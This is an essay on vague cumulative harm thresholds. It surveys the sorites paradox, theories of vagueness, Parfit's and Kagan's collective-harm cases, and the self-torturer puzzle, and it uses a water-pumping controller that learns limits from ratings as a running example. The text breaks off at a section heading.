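# Vague cumulative harm thresholds and whether learned constraints can respect them

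## What makes a harm threshold cumulative and vague

A cumulative harm is a harm that is unacceptable only as the sum of many contributions, each negligible or acceptable alone. Kernohan (1995), following the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, illustrates the idea with car exhaust in *Rights against Polluters*. No single car emits enough to hurt anyone, but the emissions of many cars can still make the air unhealthy. The threshold is the total at which such a harm becomes unacceptable. Often nobody can say what that total is, and there may be no exact total to find. Philosophers of language have long debated questions of this kind. The uncertainty becomes an engineering problem when a machine has to learn the threshold from human judgements and then stay below it.

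In an invented example, a learning controller (software that adjusts its behaviour in response to feedback) decides how much water a farm pumps out of a river. Each unit of water is worth 1 to the farm. Totals of up to 100 units a season clearly leave the fish healthy, and a total of 600 clearly ruins them. No total in between seems to mark the change. Hardly anyone would say that the fish were fine at 349 units and ruined at 350.

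Feinberg had many people in mind, each adding a little, whereas the pump is one machine adding a little many times. The sum grows in the same way. "Acceptable", as a description of the season's total, is vague: it has borderline cases and no apparent sharp boundary. A borderline case is a case to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, and 350 units is a good candidate. ("Acceptable" is also a moral word, and whether moral words are vague in the same way as "tall" is a dispute of its own.)

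### The sorites argument

The puzzle about such words goes back to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and is named after *soros*, the Greek for "heap". It uses a sorites series, a sequence of cases that runs from clearly acceptable to clearly unacceptable in steps that seem too small to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for such a series. The cases must be ordered along the dimension that determines whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last. The totals from 100 to 600, in steps of one, meet all three.

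The other ingredient is the tolerance principle, the claim that one small step never turns an acceptable case into an unacceptable one. With both in hand, the argument runs:

1. A total of 100 units is acceptable.
2. If 100 units are acceptable, so are 101.
3. If 101 units are acceptable, so are 102.
4. And so on, through 500 such conditionals, down to: if 599 units are acceptable, so are 600.
5. Therefore 600 units are acceptable.

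Each step uses a basic inference, from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". The argument also works in reverse. If 600 units are unacceptable, and taking one unit away never makes an unacceptable total acceptable, then 100 units are unacceptable too.

An obvious reply is that the tolerance principle is false. As the logician George Boolos pointed out, its general form entails absurd conditionals, such as "if 100 units are acceptable, so are 600", as well as plausible ones. But if the principle is false, then by ordinary logic there is some number *n* such that *n* units are acceptable and *n* + 1 are not, which is the kind of sharp threshold nobody believed in.

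*Language-Mastery and the Sorites Paradox* (Wright, 1976) helps explain why the principle is so compelling. Wright coined the term "tolerant" for a word with "a degree of change too small to make any difference" to whether it applies. His reasons for calling a word tolerant vary with the word. "Heap" is a word for rough judgement by eye, so it would be silli to make an order for a heap of sand depend on a count of the grains. His case for "child" is closer to the pump example. We treat children and adults differently and demand different things of them, and Wright thinks it implausible that a tiny change in maturity could decide which treatment someone gets. "Unacceptable harm" also has consequences, since someone has to stop or pay, and a single unit of water seems a poor basis for requiring either.

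Wright also considers a possible solution, which compares "acceptable" to a border. Two neighbouring states may agree that there is a border between them without having agreed where it is, and it does not follow that one pace towards the other country always leaves you in the one you started from. Perhaps people who see no decisive unit have likewise confused a boundary that nobody has placed with a rule that there is none. Wright argues that this comparison fails for anyone who thinks speakers can discover the rules of their language by reflecting on how they use it, because such reflection reveals rules that really do tolerate small changes. He concludes that this is a serious problem for the view of language as rule-following, since no consistent pattern of behaviour could carry out rules like these. A controller with the standing instructions "100 is fine", "600 is forbidden" and "one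 more unit never makes the difference" would have the same problem, because it could not follow all three.

In the spoken version, called the forced march, a questioner leads a speaker along the series one case at a time and demands a verdict on each. The speaker never has a good reason to change the answer, yet has to change it before the end. A pump that moves water one unit at a time goes through a similar series, with a gain of 1 at every step. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington mentions two everyday examples, the unwelcome task that one could always just as well do tomorrow and the dieter for whom one chocolate makes no difference worth caring about.

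### A limit nobody knows and a limit with no exact location

Suppose the river has a tipping point. At 411 units the fish still spawn, but at 412 the shallows dry out and the population collapses. The limit is then sharp, and the only problem is that nobody has found it. Ecologists report such thresholds. According to *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists*, some ecosystems absorb substantial disturbance without a matching loss of function but respond non-linearly when it becomes more severe, more frequent or longer-lasting, though it is difficult to predict where. How common such thresholds are is unsettled, and *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* describes evidence on both sides.

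Now suppose instead that the fish decline smoothly, by a few with each unit, and that a biologist supplies the exact count for every total from 0 to 600. It is still unclear at which count the loss becomes unacceptable, and more data about the fish would not settle the question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* makes the same distinction, using the terms "relative" and "absolute" borderline cases. A boy may be a borderline case of "obese" relative to a glance at him, but his mother can get closer to an answer with a scale and a formula, and closer still with a chart. If no possible inquiry would settle the question, he is an absolute borderline case, and we suspect that the problem lies in the word rather than the measurements. Many philosophers describe absolute borderline cases as indeterminate, meaning that there is no settled fact about them, rather than an unknown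 one.

Both problems can occur in the same river. If the river would collapse at 412, everyone has a strong reason to stop before then, but 350 could still be a borderline case. It is also easy to declare a limit indeterminate too early. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected to every verdict of indeterminacy because he thought it gave people permission to give up. Some history supports him. Many physicists stopped asking whether cold is the absence of heat or heat the absence of cold after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as having no answer. Similarly, a farm that wants to keep pumping has a motive to call the limit indeterminate before anyone has counted the fish.

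### What the theories of vagueness imply for 350 units

Epistemicists think that vagueness is ignorance. On their view, the tolerance principle is false because one particular unit between 100 and 600 turns an acceptable total into an unacceptable one, though nobody can find out which. A total of 350 is therefore either acceptable or not. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of the view, explains the ignorance with a margin for error. To know that 350 units are acceptable, one needs 351 to be acceptable as well, since otherwise a correct verdict would be luck. Even true verdicts close to the line therefore fall short of knowledge. The theory keeps ordinary logic intact, but it requires believing that the loose, shifting way people use words fixes a line precise to one unit, which even its defenders grant is hard to believe.

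Supervaluationists consider the many admissible ways of making a vague word exact, called sharpenings. One sharpening of "acceptable" might put the limit at 290 units, another at 291, another at 420. A statement is true if it is true on all sharpenings and false if it is false on all of them. "350 units are acceptable" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither. The tolerance principle is false, because every sharpening has a last acceptable total. But that total varies between sharpenings, so it is not true of any particular number that it is the last. Critics object to accepting "there is a last acceptable total" while rejecting every candidate.

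Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. Suppose the degree to which *n* units are acceptable falls in a straight line from 1 at 100 units to 0 at 600, so that it equals (600 − *n*)/500. Then "350 units are acceptable" is true to degree 0.5. Under a standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional falls short of full truth only by the amount that its "then" part is less true than its "if" part. Each of the 500 conditionals in the argument therefore has degree 0.998. That is close enough to true for one step, but 500 losses of 0.002 add up to 1, the whole distance from true to false. This is an attractive diagnosis of a cumulative problem, but the straight line was an arbitrary choice, and critics ask what could make 0.5 the right number for 350 and 0.498 the right number for 351. They also object that "350 units are acceptable and not acceptable" comes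 out half true, when one might expect it to be simply false.

Contextualists hold that the standard shifts. Any speaker who compares 350 and 351 units side by side will treat them alike, so each instance of the tolerance principle looks true while one is considering it. The general claim fails because it needs one fixed standard for all the steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the shifting standard to the horizon, which retreats as you walk towards it. On this account, 350 units may count as acceptable in one setting and not in another, and the order of the questions can make the difference. Diana Raffman predicted that someone who has switched verdicts on the way up a series will keep the new verdict on the way back down for some cases that had received the old one. One objection is that the argument can be set up to hold the standard still, for instance by presenting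 the premises in scrambled order. Another is that an argument exists whether or not anybody is thinking it through, so facts about the thinker cannot be the whole solution.

The tolerance principle is not fully true as a generalisation under any of these theories, so "one more unit never matters" is a bad rule to build into a controller, whichever theory is right. The theories differ on what, if anything, is wrong with pumping the 350th unit.

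### The borderline zone has no sharp edges

Replacing the exact limit with three zones, for totals that are fine, totals that are doubtful and totals that ruin the fish, swaps one implausible boundary for two. If 180 units are definitely acceptable, surely 181 are too, so it is hard to say where the doubtful totals begin. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that the borderline cases have borderline cases of their own.

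*The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness* (Wright, 2010) quotes, in order to attack it, Michael Dummett's example of hills and mountains. If we invent the word "eminence" for whatever is neither definitely a hill nor definitely a mountain, some things will still be neither definitely hills nor definitely eminences. Dummett thought this would go on forever. Wright agrees that the new word would not bring precision, but he denies that an endless hierarchy of kinds of borderline case follows.

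Wright suggests that the temptation to posit further layers of indeterminacy comes partly from comparing two kinds of series. A definition of "pearl" might cover natural pearls, exclude plastic ones and leave artificial pearls undecided. If the three kinds are laid out in a row, the undecided stretch starts and stops abruptly. A row of colour patches from red to orange has no such breaks, and people posit the further layers to explain the smooth transition. The condition of the fish resembles the colour series, whereas a water permit that allowed 100 units, banned 600 and left the rest undecided would have abrupt breaks like those in the row of pearls.

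Sceptics add that nobody outside philosophy talks about borderline borderline cases. Defenders answer that people avoid repeating "borderline" because the result is confusing, which doesn't make it meaningless. The dispute changes little for the pump, since neither side offers a way to find where the doubtful totals start. The rule "stop when you reach the borderline zone" is therefore cautious but not definite. The farm can stop at 100, but nothing about the fish makes 100 a better limit than 101.

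### Learned constraints and raters

Nobody can justify a particular number for the pump's limit, so an engineer might try to have the controller learn it. A learned constraint is a limit on behaviour that a machine infers from ratings, comparisons or demonstrations. Formal models usually express it as a cap on accumulated cost. Raters, who can be people or models, might read descriptions of seasons with different totals and mark each one "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

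The entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that training a standard classifier on labels like these fits a function that gives each new case a probability of belonging to the category. For the pump, that function would probably be close to 1 at 100 units and close to 0 at 600, sloping in between. Someone still has to choose the probability at which the pump shuts off, and that choice depends partly on how bad it would be to stop too late or too early. If the chosen cut-off falls at 347 units, the machine has an exact limit, but that exactness comes from the fitting and the choice of cut-off and is no evidence that the harm has an exact threshold.

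The slope is harder to interpret. The same entry models "tall" with a threshold that varies at random around 180 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5. If the pump's threshold varies in the same way, with an invented mean of 350 units and a standard deviation of 50, about 84 per cent of verdicts will be "acceptable" at 300 units, half at 350 and 16 per cent at 400. A single exact threshold at 350 would produce identical percentages if raters misjudged the totals with a random error of the same size. Raters do contradict one another and themselves in borderline cases. People disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, for example, and the same person may answer differently on different occasions. But the percentages alone can't show whether the variation comes from a vague threshold or from errors in judging the totals.

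That leaves two questions. How should an agent act in the borderline zone, where each additional unit brings a gain and no single unit seems to do the damage? And when are inconsistent ratings evidence of such a zone, rather than of careless raters or a sharp limit that raters perceive poorly?

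## Arguments about many people who each add an imperceptible amount

Philosophers have mostly studied the borderline zone using cases in which each contribution comes from a different person. The best known is Derek Parfit's harmless torturers, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the version that most later writers use, a victim is wired to a machine with a dial, and a thousand torturers each turn it up by one notch. Each notch adds so little current that the victim can't tell any setting from the one before, yet he feels nothing at the lowest setting and is in agony at the highest. Every torturer can say that the victim would have felt the same without his notch.

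Parfit also describes a case with the same structure in which the small contributions help people. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart going to ten thousand men suffering from thirst in the desert. The water will be shared equally, so each pint gives each man one extra drop, which seems too little to relieve anybody's thirst.

Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, explains the difficulty with four claims that all look plausible and cannot all be true:

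- Whether an act is wrong depends only on the consequences of that act, with everyone else's acts held fixed.
- An act is wrong only if those consequences include harm that somebody experiences, or can expect to.
- In some cases the acts together cause experienced harm, although no single act changes what anybody experiences.
- Every act that adds to the total in such a case is wrong.

Parfit considered two solutions. One is to say that harm need not be noticeable, so making a pain worse by less than the sufferer can detect is still a harm. In his original version there are also a thousand victims, and each torturer adds a notch to all of them, so one torturer's tiny harms add up to a large one. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, finds it hard to believe that pain can get worse imperceptibly, even if other harms can, because what is bad about pain is how it feels. An extra notch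 raises the current and perhaps makes some neurons fire faster, but if the victim feels no different, it is unclear what has got worse for him.

Parfit's other solution, which he thought less controversial, is to judge the acts together. An act that harms nobody may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. But Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks what makes an act part of the set. A torturer whose notch makes no difference can reply that the other 999 did the harm and that his act was never part of it. Parfit added principles to settle which acts belong, but later admitted that they left out the acts he wanted to condemn. Spiekermann reports another objection, which Bart Gruzalski and Michael Otsuka both raised. Parfit's solution requires that some set of acts be the least harmful, which is hard to reconcile with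 the claim that one act more or less never matters.

Dividing the blame equally doesn't work either. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, equal shares credit each with five lives. The fifth rescuer could then justify joining in even if that meant letting someone else die whom he might have saved. Kagan takes this example from Parfit and adds that a person's share of a result doesn't measure what their own act changed.

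### Expected harm when one act may be the trigger

Kagan wants to keep the consequentialist test, on which an act is wrong only because of the difference it makes or can be expected to make. His first argument is about what he calls triggering cases, where most acts change nothing but one changes a lot.

He begins with a butcher who sells factory-farmed chickens, and assumes that each chicken suffers more than its buyer enjoys eating it. The butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold another 25. So 24 of every 25 purchases have no effect on any chicken, and the other causes 25 more to be raised and killed. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens. Since 1/25 × 25 = 1, the expected harm is one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered the birds one at a time. The expected harm is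 the same for any crate size, because if every *T*th sale triggers an order for *T* chickens, each shopper has a 1 in *T* chance of triggering it.

Kagan then corrects a detail by making the effect of a purchase depend on the day's total rather than the shopper's place in the queue. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one of them, including the fiftieth, had stayed away. If exactly 50 people buy one, each of them could have prevented the second crate by staying away. A shopper who can't predict the day's total still has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group whose size is a multiple of 25.

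The river that collapses at 412 units is a triggering case. Suppose that many farmers now share it, and that one of them is considering taking an extra unit, worth 1. The farmer knows only that the others' total is equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 599. The extra unit causes the collapse only if the others have taken exactly 411, and the chance of that is 1 in 500. If the fish are worth 5,000, the expected loss is 10, ten times the gain. The farmer can work this out without knowing that the limit is 412, because any limit from 101 to 600 gives the same answer.

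Kagan accepts that his argument depends on the buyer not knowing how many other people will buy. He imagines a phone call from the "New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption", who prove to him that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. His purchase would be the 67th and cause no harm, so he would have no consequentialist reason to refrain.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks that people often know enough to undermine the argument. In his example, a man called Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if sales passed 18,000. Buyers who know this can be almost certain that their purchase isn't the 18,001st. Slack like this, which Budolfson calls a buffer, makes the expected effect of one purchase far smaller than the average effect.

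Hedden replies in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that a buffer moves a threshold without removing it. If thresholds are further apart, a purchase is less likely to cross one, but each crossing should have a larger effect. Richard's buyers can ignore the risk because Budolfson has told them Richard's sales record and printing rule. Nobody, not even industry experts, knows the equivalent facts about the world's chicken supply. Hedden seems right about chickens, though he grants that no argument made before seeing the evidence could cover every case. A river with a public gauge may be more like the T-shirt case. If the gauge reads 150 late in the season and ecologists put any collapse well above 300, one more unit adds almost no expected harm.

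### Kagan's argument against imperceptible steps

None of this applies to the torturers if every notch is imperceptible, because then no single notch has any chance of making the victim feel worse. Kagan's second argument is that such a series of notches can't exist.

He replaces the dial with a thousand switches and asks the victim the same question in each state: "are you in pain?"

1. With no switches on, the victim answers "no".
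2. If two neighbouring states feel the same, he gives the same answer in both.
3. Suppose that every state feels the same as its neighbour. Then he answers "no" with one switch on, "no" with two, and so on up to a thousand.
4. But with a thousand switches on he is in agony and answers "yes".
5. So at least one state feels different from the one before it.

Kagan expects the victim to move from a calm "no" to a scream in stages, perhaps first hesitating and then reporting something too mild to call pain. States 66 and 67 could also seem identical side by side, even though 66 feels just like having no switches on and 67 does not. If at least one step in every such series makes a felt difference, the torturers are a triggering case after all, and each of them risks being the one who makes the victim feel worse.

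Kagan's argument looks a lot like the sorites argument run backwards, and Nefsky said so in a reply published the same year. Barnett, in *No Free Lunch*, sets out her reply as a dilemma. If Kagan leaves out the victim's answers, he is arguing that the pain must have got worse at some particular step because it is worse at the end. That treats the sorites "as though it were a simple reductio proof", when the puzzle is whether a vague boundary has to fall at some step. If he keeps the answers in, some answer has to change first, but it may have changed for a reason other than the pain. Nefsky compares the victim to a meter that registers only whole kilovolts while someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time. Once the voltage is close to one kilovolt, the display could flip at any moment, and a draught or a loose part may determine when, so it would be a mistake to attribute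 the change to the last billionth of a volt.

The meter example is a good warning against reading too much into one change of answer. But one of the increases may still have been decisive, as Richard Yetter Chappell points out in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). With the draught and the loose part exactly as they were, there is some lowest voltage at which the display would still have flipped. The increase that reached that voltage mattered, even if the display flipped only after a later one.

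Kagan denies that he has solved the sorites. He claims only that some grain must make a perceptible difference to the pile, which leaves open whether any grain turns it into a heap. His argument therefore depends on the felt amount of pain mattering, whatever the word "pain" applies to. Hedden builds on this without relying on the victim's reports. "Exactly as painful as" is a relation like "exactly as tall as", so if A is exactly as painful as B, and B as C, then A is exactly as painful as C. If every state were exactly as painful as its neighbour, the thousandth would be exactly as painful as the first. But A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, even though A can be told apart from C. Two people whose heights differ by less than anyone could ever measure are still not exactly the same height. Similarly, the victim's pain can increase even if he can't tell any state from the next.

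### A threshold that nobody feels

Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that every case of this kind has a threshold under each of three theories of vagueness: the epistemic view, supervaluationism and three-valued logic. On the epistemic view and supervaluationism, the dial has a first painful setting, just as the pump had a last acceptable total. Three-valued logic allows statements that are neither true nor false, but there must still be a first setting at which "not in pain" is no longer true.

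Kagan's conclusion that a threshold exists therefore survives Nefsky's objections, but his moral conclusion does not automatically follow, because these theories don't require the victim to notice when the threshold is crossed. If only perceptible differences matter morally, as Kagan's opponents and sometimes Kagan himself assume, a torturer might turn the notch at which "in pain" becomes true and still do nothing that matters. Gunnemyr also rejects two ways of repairing the argument. One treats "cannot perceive the difference between" as transitive, which is controversial. The other assumes that the hidden difference can always be exposed by comparison with a third state, as when 66 and 67 are each compared with no current at all, but there may not always be such a state.

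The gap closes if imperceptible differences in pain can matter, and Hedden gives a good reason to think they can. An animal might feel many levels of pain but have no capacity to make judgements about them. It couldn't know that any two of its pains differed, yet nobody would conclude that moving it from a slight pain to a severe one does no harm. This is close to Parfit's imperceptible harms, except that the victim does feel more pain but can't know it by comparing two neighbouring states.

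### Graded harm under a vague label

Chappell thinks most of the puzzle comes from attending to labels. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* discusses Nefsky's example of a village that overfishes its lake. Nefsky had suggested that there might be no sharp boundary between a fish population that can replenish itself healthily and one that can't, in which case no single fish would make the difference. Chappell answers that each fish removed, or each few fish, leaves the population slightly less able to recover. On his view, the harm comes in degrees, and only the point at which people stop calling the population "healthy" is vague.

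This description is right for the river whose fish decline smoothly, and it makes the farm's problem easier. Suppose that the *n*th unit does damage worth *n*/350 and brings in 1. The hundredth unit then does damage worth about 0.29, and the 400th about 1.14. The farm should stop at 350, because every unit after that does more damage than it is worth, and it can work this out without having to decide whether a total of 350 is "acceptable". The same is true of air pollution that makes people a little more ill with each added dose, and of pain, if Hedden is right about it.

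A fish stock that collapses is different, because the harm isn't graded between 411 and 412 units. Chappell doesn't need it to be, since he agrees that expected harm deals with this kind of case. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), he adds that luck changes nothing essential. Whether the fish recover may depend on the weather and many other accidents, but given those accidents, there was a limit to how many could be removed without preventing recovery, even if nobody could predict it.

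The objection is weakest for harms where the category itself, such as unfairness, seems to matter. In Nefsky's example, two poor communities have an equal claim to a large supply of clean water. A fair division gives them approximately equal amounts, and a few more drops for one side don't make it less fair. A commenter on Chappell's post raised this example, and Chappell called it more compelling than the others. He suggested that each drop away from equality might be very slightly unfair, or that there might be an exact point, which nobody can know, where unfairness begins. The commenter thought that only rough equality matters, which seems closer to how people treat fairness.

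Rights raise the same difficulty. If a city's cameras photograph a woman in the street, one picture doesn't violate her privacy, but ten thousand pictures, put in order, could show where she sleeps, worships and sees her doctor. The intrusion grows by degrees, as Chappell would say, but a right is either respected or violated, and she is owed an apology and a remedy only if hers was violated. A court that knew exactly how intrusive each picture was still wouldn't know when to step in. She can also be wronged without noticing anything, just as a Peeping Tom wrongs someone who never discovers him.

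So if the harm is a quantity and someone can weigh it against the gain, grading the harm removes the need for a threshold. Often no one can weigh the two. The figure of *n*/350 was easy to invent, but a real farmer would have to decide how many fish a tonne of wheat is worth.

### Tiny contributions on a staircase

Barnett argues against the claim that a single drop of water can never make a thirsty person's suffering better or worse. He wants an argument that doesn't take one sufferer through a series of states, because Nefsky's objection applies to arguments that do.

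In his first attempt, Barnett imagines 10,000 thirsty travellers and 5,000 pints of water, with 10,000 drops in each pint. Nobody's canteen holds more than a pint, so at least 5,000 people must get some. Suppose the water has been shared out in the best possible way, and one drop is then taken from everyone who has any. If single drops never matter, nobody is worse off, and there is at least half a pint to give to somebody who needs it. The best possible distribution would then have been improved, which is absurd. Barnett admits that someone who thinks single drops never matter can reply that there is no best distribution, since suffering may be too imprecise for there to be one.

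The second version rules out this escape. The travellers come to a staircase of 10,000 steps and one stands on each step. The canteen on the first step holds one drop, the canteen on the second holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. The woman at the bottom proposes moving to the top while everyone else moves down one step. She would gain nearly a pint, and the others would lose a drop each, which supposedly makes no difference to them, so total suffering should fall. But there would still be one person on every step, so if the travellers are all alike, the total can't have changed. If they repeat the move 10,000 times, each round is an improvement by the same reasoning, yet everyone ends up back where they started.

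This is a strong argument, although a stubborn defender might say that the staircase is itself a sorites series with a person at every step. It shows only that some drop makes a difference to someone, not that every drop does or how much of a difference it makes. A pint of water that gives ten thousand men an extra drop each has many more chances to matter than a single notch on one victim's dial.

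### Helping, and belonging to a group that harms

Nefsky's own answer is that an act can help even if it won't make a difference (Nefsky 2016, in *Featured Philosop-her*). She starts from the thought that people refrain from polluting, or pour in their pint, because doing so could help. On her view, a causal contribution helps only if it makes progress towards the outcome and isn't superfluous. Roughly, a pint makes progress as long as the men might still go thirsty partly because too few pints were poured in. If the cart already holds more than they can drink, another pint is superfluous.

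Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, objects that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that any reason to act in those cases must differ from the one Nefsky identifies. It is hard to see what progress consists of if the outcome is the same with or without it. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, suggests that as long as the outcome could still go either way, each contribution makes a difference by bringing it closer to happening, even when the outcome doesn't depend on that contribution. A torturer's notch brings agony closer in the same sense. It is less clear whether closeness matters for its own sake or only because it raises somebody's risk.

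Nefsky insists on an answer of this kind because she thinks appeals to the group aren't enough on their own. Christopher Kutz holds that people share responsibility for what they do together when each intends to do their part. But Nefsky (2023) argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that someone who believes their pint is useless has no reason to regard pouring it as doing their part. If expressing solidarity were enough, they could do so by holding up a banner and keep the water. Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren drop the requirement of intention and count as a participant anyone who adds to the relevant quantity, such as the water in the cart, when enough others add to it too. They extend this to merely possible groups, which goes too far. Nefsky observes that it would give her a reason not to walk down her quiet street, since a crowd would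 be crushed if the whole city did the same.

In *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, which combines excerpts from articles published in 2017 and 2023, Vance defends a narrower form of the group-based answer. He accepts that a single torturer, or a single drive in a large car, causes no harm at all. But he argues that an act is still wrong, unless something outweighs it, if it makes you a member of a group whose acts together cause severe harm, you intend or at least foresee that harm, and refraining would take little sacrifice.

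Vance's main example is a car with an innocent person trapped inside. Four people are pushing it off a cliff, though three would be enough. They know what will happen, but they mean no harm and only want some light exercise. A jogger sees that his help will change nothing and joins in, also for the exercise. Almost everyone will agree that the jogger acts wrongly. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had objected that a principle of this kind would condemn someone in a noisy airport for saying loudly that he wished everyone would be quiet, when the noise is making people miss their flights. Vance answers that the remark is wrong if staff have handed out leaflets explaining that a courier with a donated kidney can't hear the announcements, and that the patient will die if the courier misses her flight.

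The car example shows that a redundant act can be wrong. It helps less with imperceptible acts, because the car has an exact trigger, at three people, and the jogger pushes as hard as anyone. Vance also does little to answer Nefsky's question about membership. His terms "severe" and "little" are vague too, as he more or less concedes when he says that the duty weakens as the harm becomes less serious or less certain. A farm using his principle to decide whether to pump the 350th unit would first have to decide whether the damage at that total was severe.

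### One contributor who cannot see the total

One argument applies to a contributor who knows very little about the others, and it doesn't depend on where the threshold is. Hedden developed it for cases in which no step makes things worse. In one of them, each switch makes the victim's pain more intense but also changes its kind, alternating between throbbing and burning. A slightly stronger burning pain may be neither better nor worse than a throbbing one, nor exactly as bad. The pains before and after each step then can't be ranked, but the last state is still far worse than the first.

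On the shared river, the others' total is equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 599. The final total ranges from 100 to 599 if the farm leaves its unit in the river, and from 101 to 600 if it pumps, with every total in the range equally likely. Totals from 101 to 599 have the same probability either way, so they cancel out. Pumping replaces a 1 in 500 chance of ending at 100 with a 1 in 500 chance of ending at 600. Everyone agrees that 100 is fine and 600 is ruinous. Since the unit is worth 1, pumping makes sense only if the whole difference between a healthy river and a ruined one is worth less than 500. This argument doesn't require anyone to decide whether 350 is harmful, or even to believe that there is a threshold.

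Hedden says that this depends on a disputed rule for choosing between outcomes that can't be fully ranked. Under a rival rule, a person may go ahead if they are certain that their act won't bring about a worse outcome, whatever the others do. The calculation also takes the others' choices as fixed, which would be an odd assumption about many copies of one system. The argument weakens as the contributor learns more about what the others will do. If they are certain to take 700 units, the river is lost anyway. Chappell, in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), thinks that holding back is then pointless and that the others are at fault. Even given the same facts about the river, Vance would still condemn the extra unit, provided that the farm could easily do without it.

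Many of the other disagreements are about facts. Someone has to count the fish to find out whether they decline smoothly or collapse, and Kagan leaves it to psychologists to explain why people overlook small differences between neighbouring pains. How much a contributor can know about the total also varies from case to case. Each torturer adds one notch and never learns how many others have done the same, while a farmer with the only pump on the river can read the meter after every unit pumped.

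## Arguments about one agent who repeats a small harm

A farmer with the only pump on the river can stop pumping whenever he likes, but he may never find a good moment to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls this a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice in a series seems to suit a person's concerns perfectly well but the series as a whole serves those concerns badly.

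Philosophers usually discuss the problem through Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle of the self-torturer, whose original set-up White (2015) quotes in *The Problem of Self-Torture*. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings differ by so little that he can't feel the change. At the start of each week he may try out any settings he likes before the dial returns to where it was. He can then leave it there or advance it by one, and each advance earns him $10,000. He may never turn it back. At 1,000 he would have $10 million and constant pain for the rest of his life, and he would gladly return all the money to be at 0 again.

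Every week he can reason that the next setting will feel the same and that he will be $10,000 richer. So he prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000 over 999, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Together, these preferences violate transitivity, the assumption that anyone who prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A. Standard rational choice theory represents preferences with numbers called utilities, and assigns higher numbers to whatever a person prefers. No set of numbers can rise at each of a thousand steps and still end lower than it began, so orthodox theorists call the man irrational. Yet most people would take $10,000 for a change they couldn't feel, and most would refuse any amount of money for lifelong agony.

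Quinn wanted steps so small that the man couldn't detect them even by comparing both settings with a third. Tenenbaum and Raffman show in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that not every step can be that small. Their proof uses the lowest setting that he can tell apart from 0. He can't tell the setting just before it from 0, so comparing both settings with 0 reveals the difference between them. The proof assumes that such a lowest setting exists, which someone who thinks "can tell apart" is vague might question. But the puzzle remains even if he can feel every step, because $10,000 still seems worth a barely noticeable increase in pain.

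The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) finds the same temptation in climate policy. A single rise in fuel tax costs voters money but by itself makes no meaningful difference to the climate, so voting against it can seem as reasonable as turning the dial.

### How often a setting feels "moderately painful"

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, think Quinn's argument goes wrong. According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, Arntzenius and McCarthy change the trial period so that the man experiences the settings many times in different orders and describes each one, using terms such as "not painful", "slightly painful" and "moderately painful". Afterwards he sees how often he used each description at each setting. He describes the first and last settings very differently, so the frequencies must differ between at least one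 pair of neighbouring settings. For example, he might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent, while the figures for the next setting are 96 and 4 per cent.

A difference of 0.3 percentage points is large enough, because if the frequency of "not painful" falls from 100 per cent to 0 over a thousand steps, the average fall is only 0.1 points a step. Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that the man would be unreasonable to ignore such evidence. He should expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the extra pain will outweigh the extra money. His claim that the next setting is always better is then false, and his preferences need not be circular.

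Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the agent may care only about how he feels now, and that the words he would use on other occasions don't show that he feels any different now. This objection is weak if Hedden is right that pain can increase without the sufferer being able to tell.

Tenenbaum and Raffman have a better objection, which concerns single choices. If one particular step is the first that isn't worth the money, it isn't worth the money even when it is the only step offered. Suppose Barry has chronic back pain as bad as one of the middle settings. Some trustworthy scientists offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make his back worse by an amount he can't detect. He knows that many such injections would leave him in agony, but they want to give him only one. It seems absurd that he should refuse. Tenenbaum and Raffman call the principle behind this Non-Segmentation. Under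 this principle, the self-torturer must stop before the end of the series, but he may accept any one of its steps if it comes alone.

Richard Yetter Chappell rejects the principle in *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016). He argues that if a hundred equal increases in pain, each with the same payment, aren't worth it as a package, then the average increase isn't worth its payment. The first few may be, because money matters more to someone who has little, but then the hundredth must be a bad bargain even by itself. The arithmetic is sound if the values of the steps add up to the value of the package. Quinn's defenders deny that they do, so Chappell's argument won't persuade them, but they still need to explain how the package can be a bad bargain when each of the hundred steps is a good one.

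### The smoker

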